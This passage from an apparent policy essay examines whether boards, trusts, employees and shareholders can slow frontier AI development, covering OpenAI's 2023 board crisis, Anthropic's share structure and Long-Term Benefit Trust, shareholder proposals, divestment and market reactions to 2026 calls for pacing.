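But the directors did not have the support of Microsoft or most employees, and the company depended on both. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied OpenAI's computers and held a license to its technology. On November 20 it offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to lead a new research group. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft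 had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees.

Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Consider an employee with $2 million in shares who suspects that the board is right. If the company collapses, he loses the $2 million whether he signs or not. If enough colleagues sign and the board gives in, he keeps his shares and his job. If the board refuses, he can work at Microsoft. Signing carries almost no risk for him, while refusing could leave him at a company that most of his colleagues have quit. The letter is therefore poor evidence of how many employees thought the board was wrong. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it.

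Altman was back within five days. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. The employees' letter complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The directors may have read their duties correctly, but destroying the company would have achieved little in this case, because Microsoft could have continued the work with the same people and no nonprofit above them.

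The crisis at OpenAI doesn't show whether a board can stop a dangerous release. A law firm that investigated it for the company concluded that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained their decision badly. A board that published alarming test results and asked for a two-month delay would probably have kept more of the staff on its side. But a board that has to persuade the employees and the largest investor before it can act has much less power than its legal rights suggest.

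### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give a general reason to expect such outcomes. They describe an *amoral drift*, in which a company ends up pursuing profit even though most of its owners would prefer it to behave better.

Suppose shares in a careful company are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to run it carelessly offers $110. One shareholder would gladly give up the extra $10 if that kept the company careful. But refusing to sell makes a difference only if it defeats the bid, and with a million shareholders the chance of that is tiny. She therefore sells, and so do the others, and the takeover succeeds even though they would have voted against it.

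Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published a few weeks after the OpenAI crisis. A company can shield its directors from shareholders, but it still needs huge amounts of money and a few very skilled people. Those who supply the money and skill can push the company toward profit by threatening to take them elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI's employees and Microsoft got most of its board replaced in less than a week, without anyone buying control of the company.

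One reply is that the staff may not have acted for money. Many of them liked Altman, and the board had given them only one vague sentence to weigh against years of working with him. Another is that drift can also favor safety, because people who care about it can move to a company that shares their concern, as Jan Leike did after complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

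A company can also block a hostile takeover by selling shares that don't carry control, as Anthropic has done. This addresses the mechanism Hart and Zingales describe, but not Tallarita's version, in which the pressure comes from a company's need for money and scarce talent. Anthropic needs both at least as much as OpenAI did in 2023.

### What OpenAI's foundation controls now

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. Delaware's Attorney General agreed not to object, on conditions that strengthened some of the nonprofit's powers on paper.

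The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. On questions of safety or security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order the company to halt a model's release.

This last power may be the most useful, because the committee can stop one model without dismissing anybody. Employees who would walk out if a popular chief executive were dismissed may well tolerate a delayed launch. The committee's chair can also attend meetings of the company's board, which should help with the kind of problem Toner described.

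However, the foundation is less independent than its powers suggest. At the time of the reorganization, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement required only that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, have no seat on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule decisions they had helped to make.

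The foundation itself also held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares in 2026, according to EconoTimes. If halting a release lowered their value by 5 percent, the foundation would have over $8 billion less for curing diseases and its other charitable work. Even a director who cared nothing about his own wealth could hesitate to halt a release for that reason.

### How Anthropic divides control

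Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid this conflict of interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust initially chose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three.

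The founders' controlling share is a more recent addition. Anthropic's first draft prospectus left control with the trust, and the company added the share in a later draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it made public in October, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Powers |
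|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One vote per share, together at most 49.9 percent on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | One share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few special matters |
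| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Only class A and class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits. A bidder who bought all of them would still have a minority of the general votes and no say in choosing most of the board.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, so Amodei doesn't control it alone (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the public's. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the Class F share. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, but *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the founders could give away 98 percent and keep this vote.

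The pledge weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. If Amodei gave away 80 percent of the $23 billion he held after the first day of trading, he would keep about $4.6 billion. He might also want the charities to receive as much as possible.

The founders' share has no fixed end date. It can end if the founders' joint company dissolves, or through some other events, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. It also begins to expire if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times. Founder departures therefore take at least 540 days, or about a year and a half, to end the share. Even if five of the seven founders left tomorrow, it would normally outlast the six to twelve months in which Amodei thought AI might become capable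 of taking over the internet.

After the transition, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. This protects the board against sudden takeovers, whether it is careful or careless.

The trustees choose their own successors. In October the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. All four are distinguished and have little reason to fear for their careers, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

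Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what the trust can do. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) complained that, as of early October 2026, Anthropic had still not published the trust's governing agreement or a related voting agreement that might affect how the trust appoints directors. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that such an agreement could leave the trust weak in practice even if its drafters meant well.

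### If the trust wanted to stop a release

Before Anthropic's trustees could oppose the founders over whether the company's next model is too dangerous to release, they would have to know about the danger. Anthropic must notify them in advance of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. They can also ask for an outside review of the company's periodic Risk Reports. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model, and an outside review could easily take longer than that.

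The trustees can't order the company to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them with people who agree.

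Before the stock market listing, the trust held four of the board's seven seats. If the other three directors supported the release, all four of the trust's directors would have to oppose it to block it. If each had an 80 percent chance of opposing it and they decided independently, the chance that all four would do so would be about 41 percent. The true figure would probably be higher, because directors discuss their decisions with each other.

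In practice the trust was weaker than that for much of 2026. One of its four directors resigned in May, and by October 7 it had not replaced him. Its three remaining directors could at best tie with the other three, and the chief executive, Amodei, had the right to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months the trust could not count on winning any vote that Amodei and the other two directors opposed. The trust could have filled the seat, so the founders did not arrange this.

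If the seat were filled and all four directors held firm, the trust would win the vote. The founders cannot use their 50.1 percent to remove the trust's directors. The board could order Amodei to stop, or dismiss him if he refused.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders could still overrule the trust if the employees joined them. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. This arrangement is clever because it gives the most influence to people who have given up some of their financial interest. But it also means the employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust, as employees did at OpenAI when the board and the chief executive were in conflict.

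The founders could also threaten to leave. They run much of the company's research and computing, and many of the staff would probably follow them. If they left, the trustees would control a company that might be unable to look after the models it had already built.

The founders would therefore probably win a quick dispute over one model, unless the trustees had evidence that convinced much of the staff. The trustees would have a better chance if they asked for a delay of a few weeks, because hardly anyone would resign over that. They would also have a better chance in a long dispute, because the trust can keep replacing directors.

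The structure works much better when the founders are the cautious ones. When Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model in November, investors who disliked the decision had no way to vote him out. Anthropic has protected its founders' caution well, but it protects the public much less from their mistakes. After the OpenAI crisis, according to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients and investors that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. That is less reassuring for anyone who hopes the trust would do what OpenAI's board attempted.

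### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

Both companies are also Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

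The law does not specify how much weight each of these deserves. Directors comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Suppose they release a model they think has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They could argue that it may help cure diseases, and that a less careful rival would otherwise release something similar. Sensible people make both arguments, so a court would be unlikely to overrule the directors.

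Public benefit status therefore permits directors to be careful more than it obliges them to be. That permission still matters, because shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company could complain if directors gave up a large profit just to protect strangers. Anthropic's directors can answer that their charter requires them to consider strangers, and the company has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this, but Anthropic was still valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

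Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At the first day's closing price, $2 million would buy about 20,600 Anthropic shares. Many investment funds could easily meet that requirement, as could a rich individual who bought shares in order to sue. Someone harmed by the company's models could sue for the injury, but could not sue to enforce the balancing duty without owning shares.

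The attorneys general of Delaware and California also supervise OpenAI. Its foundation is a charity, so they can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose, without needing to own shares. Anthropic has no charity above it, and its commitment to humanity depends more on its own trustees, directors and investors. This supervision is an advantage of OpenAI's structure, provided that the attorneys general understand the technology and are willing to use their power against a large employer.

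Delaware's default rules also let a company give up its public benefit status if the board proposes it and holders of a majority of the shares agree. Anthropic's founders would have enough votes on general matters to approve the change, but the board would have to propose it. The trust's directors hold most of the board seats, so in this case the founders and the trust do check each other.

### What employees can do

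Employees often know about a danger before directors or regulators do, and they are hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and, by Mowshowitz's account, more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision within days, so employees at a frontier AI company could presumably stop a reckless release if enough of them refused to work on it.

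Employee pressure has worked before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But the contract brought in little money, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

Objecting to the race itself is harder, because it means asking colleagues to give up the business that pays them. Even in their letter of July 2026, employees only appealed to the government and did not threaten to strike. Most of the strongest protests have come from individuals.

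In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He stayed at the company and said he believed it was trying its best.

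A company that lets a senior researcher warn of the danger in public is at least not hiding it. Amodei published his call for pacing a few days after Coxon resigned, though he had probably started writing it earlier. Neither man's warning required Anthropic to do anything.

Resignations can make a company less careful. Suppose that 20 of its 100 safety researchers would refuse to help with a reckless release. If 10 of them have already resigned over smaller matters, the share who would refuse falls from one in five to one in nine. A resignation may warn the public, but it also removes someone who might have objected later, when it mattered more. Someone who stays keeps that influence, along with a salary and a growing number of shares, so he may find it hard to tell whether he is staying for the influence or the money.

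In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticize the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, didn't sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never actually cancelled anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released former employees from their promises. Anthropic later acknowledged similar terms in some of its severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

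Shares can discourage criticism even without such a clause. Most holders of Anthropic shares have to wait 180 days after the listing before they can sell freely, although The Legal 500 reports that some can sell part of their holdings earlier. For many employees the wait ends in mid-May 2027. If an employee with $5 million in shares published a warning that lowered the price by 10 percent, he would lose $500,000, and his colleagues would lose money too and might resent him for it. Employees who have sold their shares have less money at risk if they speak out, but they can also afford to leave.

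Federal law protects people who report many kinds of lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. California's SB 53 goes further by protecting certain employees who speak up because they reasonably believe their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

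SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed something alarming while training a model might not qualify. To be protected, an employee must also report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. The law doesn't protect a researcher who posts a warning on social media, which is how most people learned of Coxon's warning.

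Anthropic's listing gave its employees another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. An engineer who reported that the prospectus misdescribed Anthropic's safety tests would therefore have stronger legal protection than one who reported that the tests were inadequate but accurately described.

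## What shareholders can and will do

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, anyone with about $100 could become a part owner. Shareholders in most listed companies can replace the directors if they dislike the risks management is taking. Investors could restrain a frontier AI company this way only if they had both the power to impose caution and a reason to want it.

### Who has the votes

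At Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, the founders can outvote everyone else:

| Company | Founders' votes | Where the votes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 61 percent | Zuckerberg's special shares, although he owns only about 14 percent of the company |
| Alphabet | Just over half | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shares that carry ten votes each |
| Anthropic | 50.1 percent on general matters | One share that the seven co-founders control together |

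The figures for Meta come from The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an opinion article. It also says that even after the founders' share expires, ordinary shareholders at Anthropic would need 85 percent of all Class A shares to take back the board seats that the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills.

All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 failed, as did all ten at Alphabet's in June. One Alphabet proposal, to give every share one vote, got 31 percent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have got 96 percent without the ten-vote shares, so almost all the other investors supported the proposal but didn't have enough votes to pass it.

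Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling owner, so their shareholders could in principle elect a more cautious board. But such a board would have limited influence over the frontier developers the companies finance, because Microsoft owns a minority of OpenAI and Amazon's class of Anthropic shares carries almost no votes.

### Asking the board

Investors who can't win control can still submit a *shareholder proposal*, a resolution that the company puts to a vote of all its shareholders. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, an investor needs to have held $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. An investor who buys $25,000 of Anthropic shares on the first day of trading can submit a proposal in November 2027, for a vote in 2028. In September 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be capable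 of taking over the internet within a year, which would be before that investor could submit the proposal. OpenAI isn't listed, so its investors can't use the rule.

Even a proposal that wins a majority is usually only advice to the board. Companies can also leave some proposals off the ballot, such as those about ordinary business decisions. They used to ask the SEC's staff first whether they had legal grounds. In November 2025 the staff, short of resources after a government shutdown, said it would stop reviewing most of these requests for the coming season. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that investors submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before. By June, lawyers also thought the rule on shareholder proposals might change.

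The staff's withdrawal seems to have helped Amazon keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In 2025 the company asked to exclude twelve, the staff agreed to five, and four reached the ballot. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026 and that none of them reached a vote.

Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 percent in 2026 (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). This may not mean that investors have become more demanding. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) counts 334 proposals that reached a vote in the latest season, down from 627 two seasons earlier. If the proposals that dropped out were mostly unpopular, the average would rise even if no investor had changed their mind. Proposals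 about corporate governance also get much more support than environmental and social ones (Cooley, *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*, 2026), and most AI proposals resemble the environmental and social ones.

These are some of the votes on AI:

| Company | Meeting | What the proposal requested | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on risks from how it obtains training data | About 36% |
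| Alphabet | June 2024 | A report on false information from generative AI | About 18% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A report on false information from generative AI | About 17% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Shopify | June 2026 | A responsible AI policy | 14% |
| IBM | Spring 2026 | One of the season's AI proposals | 2.4% |

Founders' votes explain part of the weak support. If Zuckerberg's 61 percent of the votes at Meta went against the proposal, more than 40 percent of the other votes were in favor. At Shopify, whose chief executive also has special voting shares, the group behind the proposal estimates that 26.7 percent of independent shareholders supported it, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026). Founders' votes do not explain the result at IBM, which has no controlling founder. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season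 Scorecard* (2026) counts eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart that spring, and all eight failed.

None of the proposals in the table would have delayed a model. They were requests for reports, committees and policies, which may be useful but leave the same people to decide on releases. Proposals with a better chance of success are often about money. SOC Investment Group (2026) has drafted one for Amazon's next annual meeting, asking what return the company earns on its AI data centers, its own models and its investments in AI laboratories. The group notes that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that its *free cash flow*, the money left after such spending, was minus $42 billion over the latest twelve months.

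Investors who worry about wasted money could slow AI development even if they don't care about safety, because less spending on data centers means less computing power for training. But they would stop worrying if the spending became profitable, which is presumably when the models would be most capable.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Shareholders can put more pressure on a company by electing directors than by submitting proposals, and they have done so before over a large external harm, climate change. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three of the twelve seats on the company's board. The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each supported at least some of the fund's candidates.

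Engine No. 1 argued to other investors on financial grounds that Exxon had spent badly for years and had no credible plan for a future in which the world burned less oil. Exxon's shares had done poorly, so even investors who cared nothing about the climate had a reason to agree. Each share also had one vote. A founder with 61 percent of the votes could have defeated the campaign alone.

In January 2022 Exxon announced that it aimed to eliminate net emissions from its own operations by 2050. The target excluded emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells, which are much larger. In 2023, after energy prices had recovered, Exxon agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The new directors may have improved Exxon's spending and planning, but they did not move the company away from oil.

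Exxon also became more aggressive toward shareholders. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that was also behind the proposals about false information at Alphabet and Meta. Arjuna had co-filed a proposal for faster emission cuts at Exxon, and Exxon continued the case after the firm withdrew the proposal. A judge dismissed the suit in June, after Arjuna promised not to submit anything similar. In 2026 Exxon's shareholders approved moving the company's legal home to Texas, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Texas lets a listed company require anyone submitting a proposal to own $1 million worth of its shares or 3 percent of them, which would exclude many of the small investors who submit proposals.

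A similar campaign at Microsoft or Amazon could succeed if investors thought the company was wasting money on AI. A campaign arguing that a profitable model was too dangerous would be much harder to win.

### Private meetings

Large investors often prefer to talk to a company privately, and sometimes this works. The Québec investor group MÉDAC, for example, withdrew some of its AI proposals after discussing them with the companies. Executives can concede more easily in private than after a public defeat.

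Private meetings are less useful for learning about a dangerous model. US rules forbid listed companies from giving selected investors important information that the rest of the market doesn't have. Investors can receive it if they promise to keep it secret, but then they can't trade on it, and most funds don't want to give up trading. Investors therefore usually discuss a company's safety policies without knowing what its latest tests found.

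The SEC also made it riskier for large funds to apply pressure. Under guidance from February 2025, an investor with more than 5 percent of a company may have to file much more detailed disclosures if it makes its support for directors depend on a change in policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant. They can still ask questions, but executives can safely ignore them if the funds are afraid to threaten to withhold support for directors.

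### Selling the shares

An investor who can't influence a company can sell its shares. Selling doesn't take money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. But if enough investors refuse to hold them, the price falls. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, which means its *cost of capital*, the return that investors demand, has risen.

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment raises companies' cost of capital in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). The effect depends on how much of the world's wealth belongs to investors who divest, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the others. If the shares move closely with the rest of the market, other investors need only a small discount to hold more of them. Using the amount of money that actually followed such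 strategies, Berk and van Binsbergen found that divestment raised the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. They calculated that investors with more than 80 percent of all wealth would have to divest to raise it by one percentage point.

Frontier AI companies might be more vulnerable than these numbers suggest. An oil company can fund itself from its profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep needing new money, so investors could hurt them by refusing to provide it. There was little sign of such a refusal in 2026. Just before Anthropic set its IPO price, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were for sale (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*). If those orders all reflected real demand, the investors behind 85 percent of them could have withdrawn and Anthropic would still have sold every share. The real margin was smaller,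 because investors who expect to receive only part of their order often ask for more than they want.

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain why voting can achieve more than selling. The $50 billion precaution in the earlier example would save the company $15 billion and the rest of the world $185 billion, so paying for it would leave the company $35 billion worse off. A shareholder with $15,000 in a company worth $1.5 trillion would bear about $350 of that loss. If her vote decided the matter, she would vote for the precaution unless she valued one of her own dollars more than half a billion dollars of other people's. If she sold her shares instead, her sale would barely affect the company, and the buyer might care less about other people than she does.

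Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that shareholder voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others and own small stakes in many companies. Selling shares leads to that outcome only if everyone cares seriously about others. If most investors are completely selfish, selling can do more good than voting, though usually not enough. Their argument for voting assumes that the company lets its shareholders decide, but Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic have arranged not to let theirs do so.

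### Going to court

Shareholders can sue a company for misleading them. If a frontier developer hid a serious danger and its share price collapsed when the truth came out, people who had bought at the inflated price could claim their losses. This gives executives a reason not to lie about safety, but they can protect themselves by disclosing the danger and going ahead. Anthropic has told investors that its technology might threaten humanity's existence, so those investors would struggle to argue that it had hidden the risk. If investors do win, the company normally pays, so its current shareholders compensate its former ones.

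Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let such a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder who sued had plausibly claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. AI companies' directors therefore have good reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports. But the duty is mainly to make a good-faith effort to stay informed, so directors who study a danger carefully and then accept it are hard to sue.

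Both kinds of lawsuit normally follow a loss. Like other damages claims, they are least useful against a catastrophe that leaves the company unable to pay.

### Who gains when one company races

Investors also need a reason to want caution. Suppose a share pays $1 a year. Investors demand a yearly return r, the payment grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability p of a catastrophe that ends all payments. The share is then worth about

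1 / (r + p − g)

A higher risk works like a higher discount rate, because shareholders are less likely to receive each future dollar. With r at 8 percent, p at 1 percent and g at 4 percent, the share is worth $20.

Now suppose one company races. Its own growth rises to 4.5 percent, but the yearly risk of catastrophe rises to 1.1 percent for everybody:

| Share | Growth | Yearly risk | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
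| Any company before the race | 4% | 1% | $20.00 |
| The racing company | 4.5% | 1.1% | $21.74 |
| Every other company | 4% | 1.1% | $19.61 |

The racing company's shareholders gain almost 9 percent even though they face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else. They would still gain as long as the yearly risk stayed below 1.5 percent, compared with 1 percent before the race. An investor who owns only this company should therefore want it to race, and might sell if it refused. Bank shareholders faced a similar temptation before 2008.

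But a *universal owner*, such as a large pension or index fund that owns a slice of nearly the whole market, should be willing to give up the gain on one company to protect the rest of its holdings. If the fund has $100 invested, including $5 in the racing company, the $5 grows to $5.43 and the other $95 shrinks to $93.14. That leaves the fund with $98.57, a loss of about 1.4 percent.

If five companies race, each adding 0.1 percentage points of risk, and only take customers from one another, they get no extra growth and every share in the market falls to $18.18. The five companies' shareholders would have done better if nobody had raced, but a company that held back alone would have lost customers to the other four. A fund that owns all five would want them all to slow down, so universal owners are the most natural supporters of pacing among investors.

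### Why universal owners seldom act

The fund in this example loses from the race only if it has less than about 18 percent of its money in the racing company. A fund can gain from the race without holding that much of Anthropic, because the AI boom has also raised the value of chipmakers and cloud companies. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If 30 percent of a fund's holdings gain from the race as the racing company did, the fund makes a profit of about 1.2 percent and no longer has a financial reason to object. This assumes that AI companies create new profits. If they take profits from other companies in the fund, the fund gains less or still loses.

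Fund managers also have different interests from their clients. Imagine an index fund with $1 trillion that charges 0.04 percent a year. Preventing a 1.4 percent loss saves its clients $14 billion but brings the manager only $5.6 million a year in extra fees. Engine No. 1's campaign reportedly cost $12.5 million, more than twice that. Clients of rival funds would get the same benefit without their managers spending anything. A loss that hits the whole market also doesn't make an index fund look bad, because investors compare the fund with the market.

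Acting together may be illegal as well as expensive. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025. A fund that asked several AI companies to slow down together could face much the same accusation.

Even a willing fund has to decide how dangerous a company is. In the example, the yearly risk rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, a change that nobody can measure. The growth shows up in quarterly results, so an analyst who recommends giving it up must be very confident in a risk estimate that colleagues can easily dispute.

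Norway's government fund comes close to an ideal universal owner. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, invests for future generations and doesn't compete for clients. In June 2026 it backed a proposal asking Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion were also pressing the company on this. The proposal concerned a serious danger, but not the pace of development, and it failed a day later along with the other proposals.

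The financial argument also leaves out most of what savers have to lose. Someone with $200,000 in the fund loses about $2,900 when her holdings fall by 1.4 percent. If the catastrophe would kill her, the race also adds 0.1 percentage points to her chance of dying each year. US government agencies typically value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million, so avoiding the extra risk is worth at least $10,000 a year. A fund manager who considers only her savings will overlook this risk.

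### The calls to slow down

AI shares fell heavily on Monday, September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay calling for pacing. In Tokyo SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13.2 percent, according to a Reuters report that appears in Business Standard's *Asian AI stocks slide as top lab CEOs call for slower development* (2026). It closed down 10.7 percent, as Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%* records. The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) give the American results:

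| Shares | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% |
| PHLX index of chipmakers | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | +4% to +7.4% |
| The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta | +12% to +14% |

In the example, ending the race would lower the racing company's shares by 8 percent and raise all the others by 2 percent. The market moved somewhat like this on September 14, when AI shares fell sharply but rising shares in the S&P 500 outnumbered falling ones by 1.3 to one. But the gains don't show that investors felt safer. Software companies had been losing value because investors feared competition from AI, so a slowdown was good news for them regardless of safety. Cybersecurity companies may have risen because Amodei had made the danger sound more urgent.

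Other news also moved prices that day. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, attacks on Saudi oil facilities had raised fears about energy supplies, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. SoftBank had its own problems, including heavy borrowing and the news that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Nobody can say how much of SoftBank's fall was due to Amodei's essay.

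Investors also disagreed about what the warnings meant. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, dismissed them as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. The UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri doubted that any major slowdown would follow, because AI companies had just started large new infrastructure projects. If most investors thought a slowdown unlikely, the price changes understate what a real one would cost them.

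The developers may have less to lose than their suppliers. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the part of the S&P 500 that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.8 percent on the same day. In *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低*, Liu (2026) quotes the fund manager David Wagner, who thought slower growth in AI spending might reduce profits but improve free cash flow. Shareholders who worry about the cost of data centers might therefore accept a slowdown, provided it applied to every company.

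Prices are an even poorer guide to the risk of extinction. An investor who expects everyone to die can't profit from being right, because no one would be left to pay him. Moving his money from AI shares to government bonds wouldn't help, because both would be worthless. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if many people believed extinction was near, long-term interest rates should rise instead, because people would save less for a future they didn't expect to see. Rates did rise that September, but inflation and borrowing are enough to explain the increase.

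The events of September 14 do show that many investors expected to lose money if AI development slowed. That gives them a reason to oppose pacing, but not necessarily the power to stop it. Lenders seem to have been less worried. A day after SoftBank's fall, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had secured an $11.87 billion loan for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had aimed for.

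### Buying shares in a possible catastrophe

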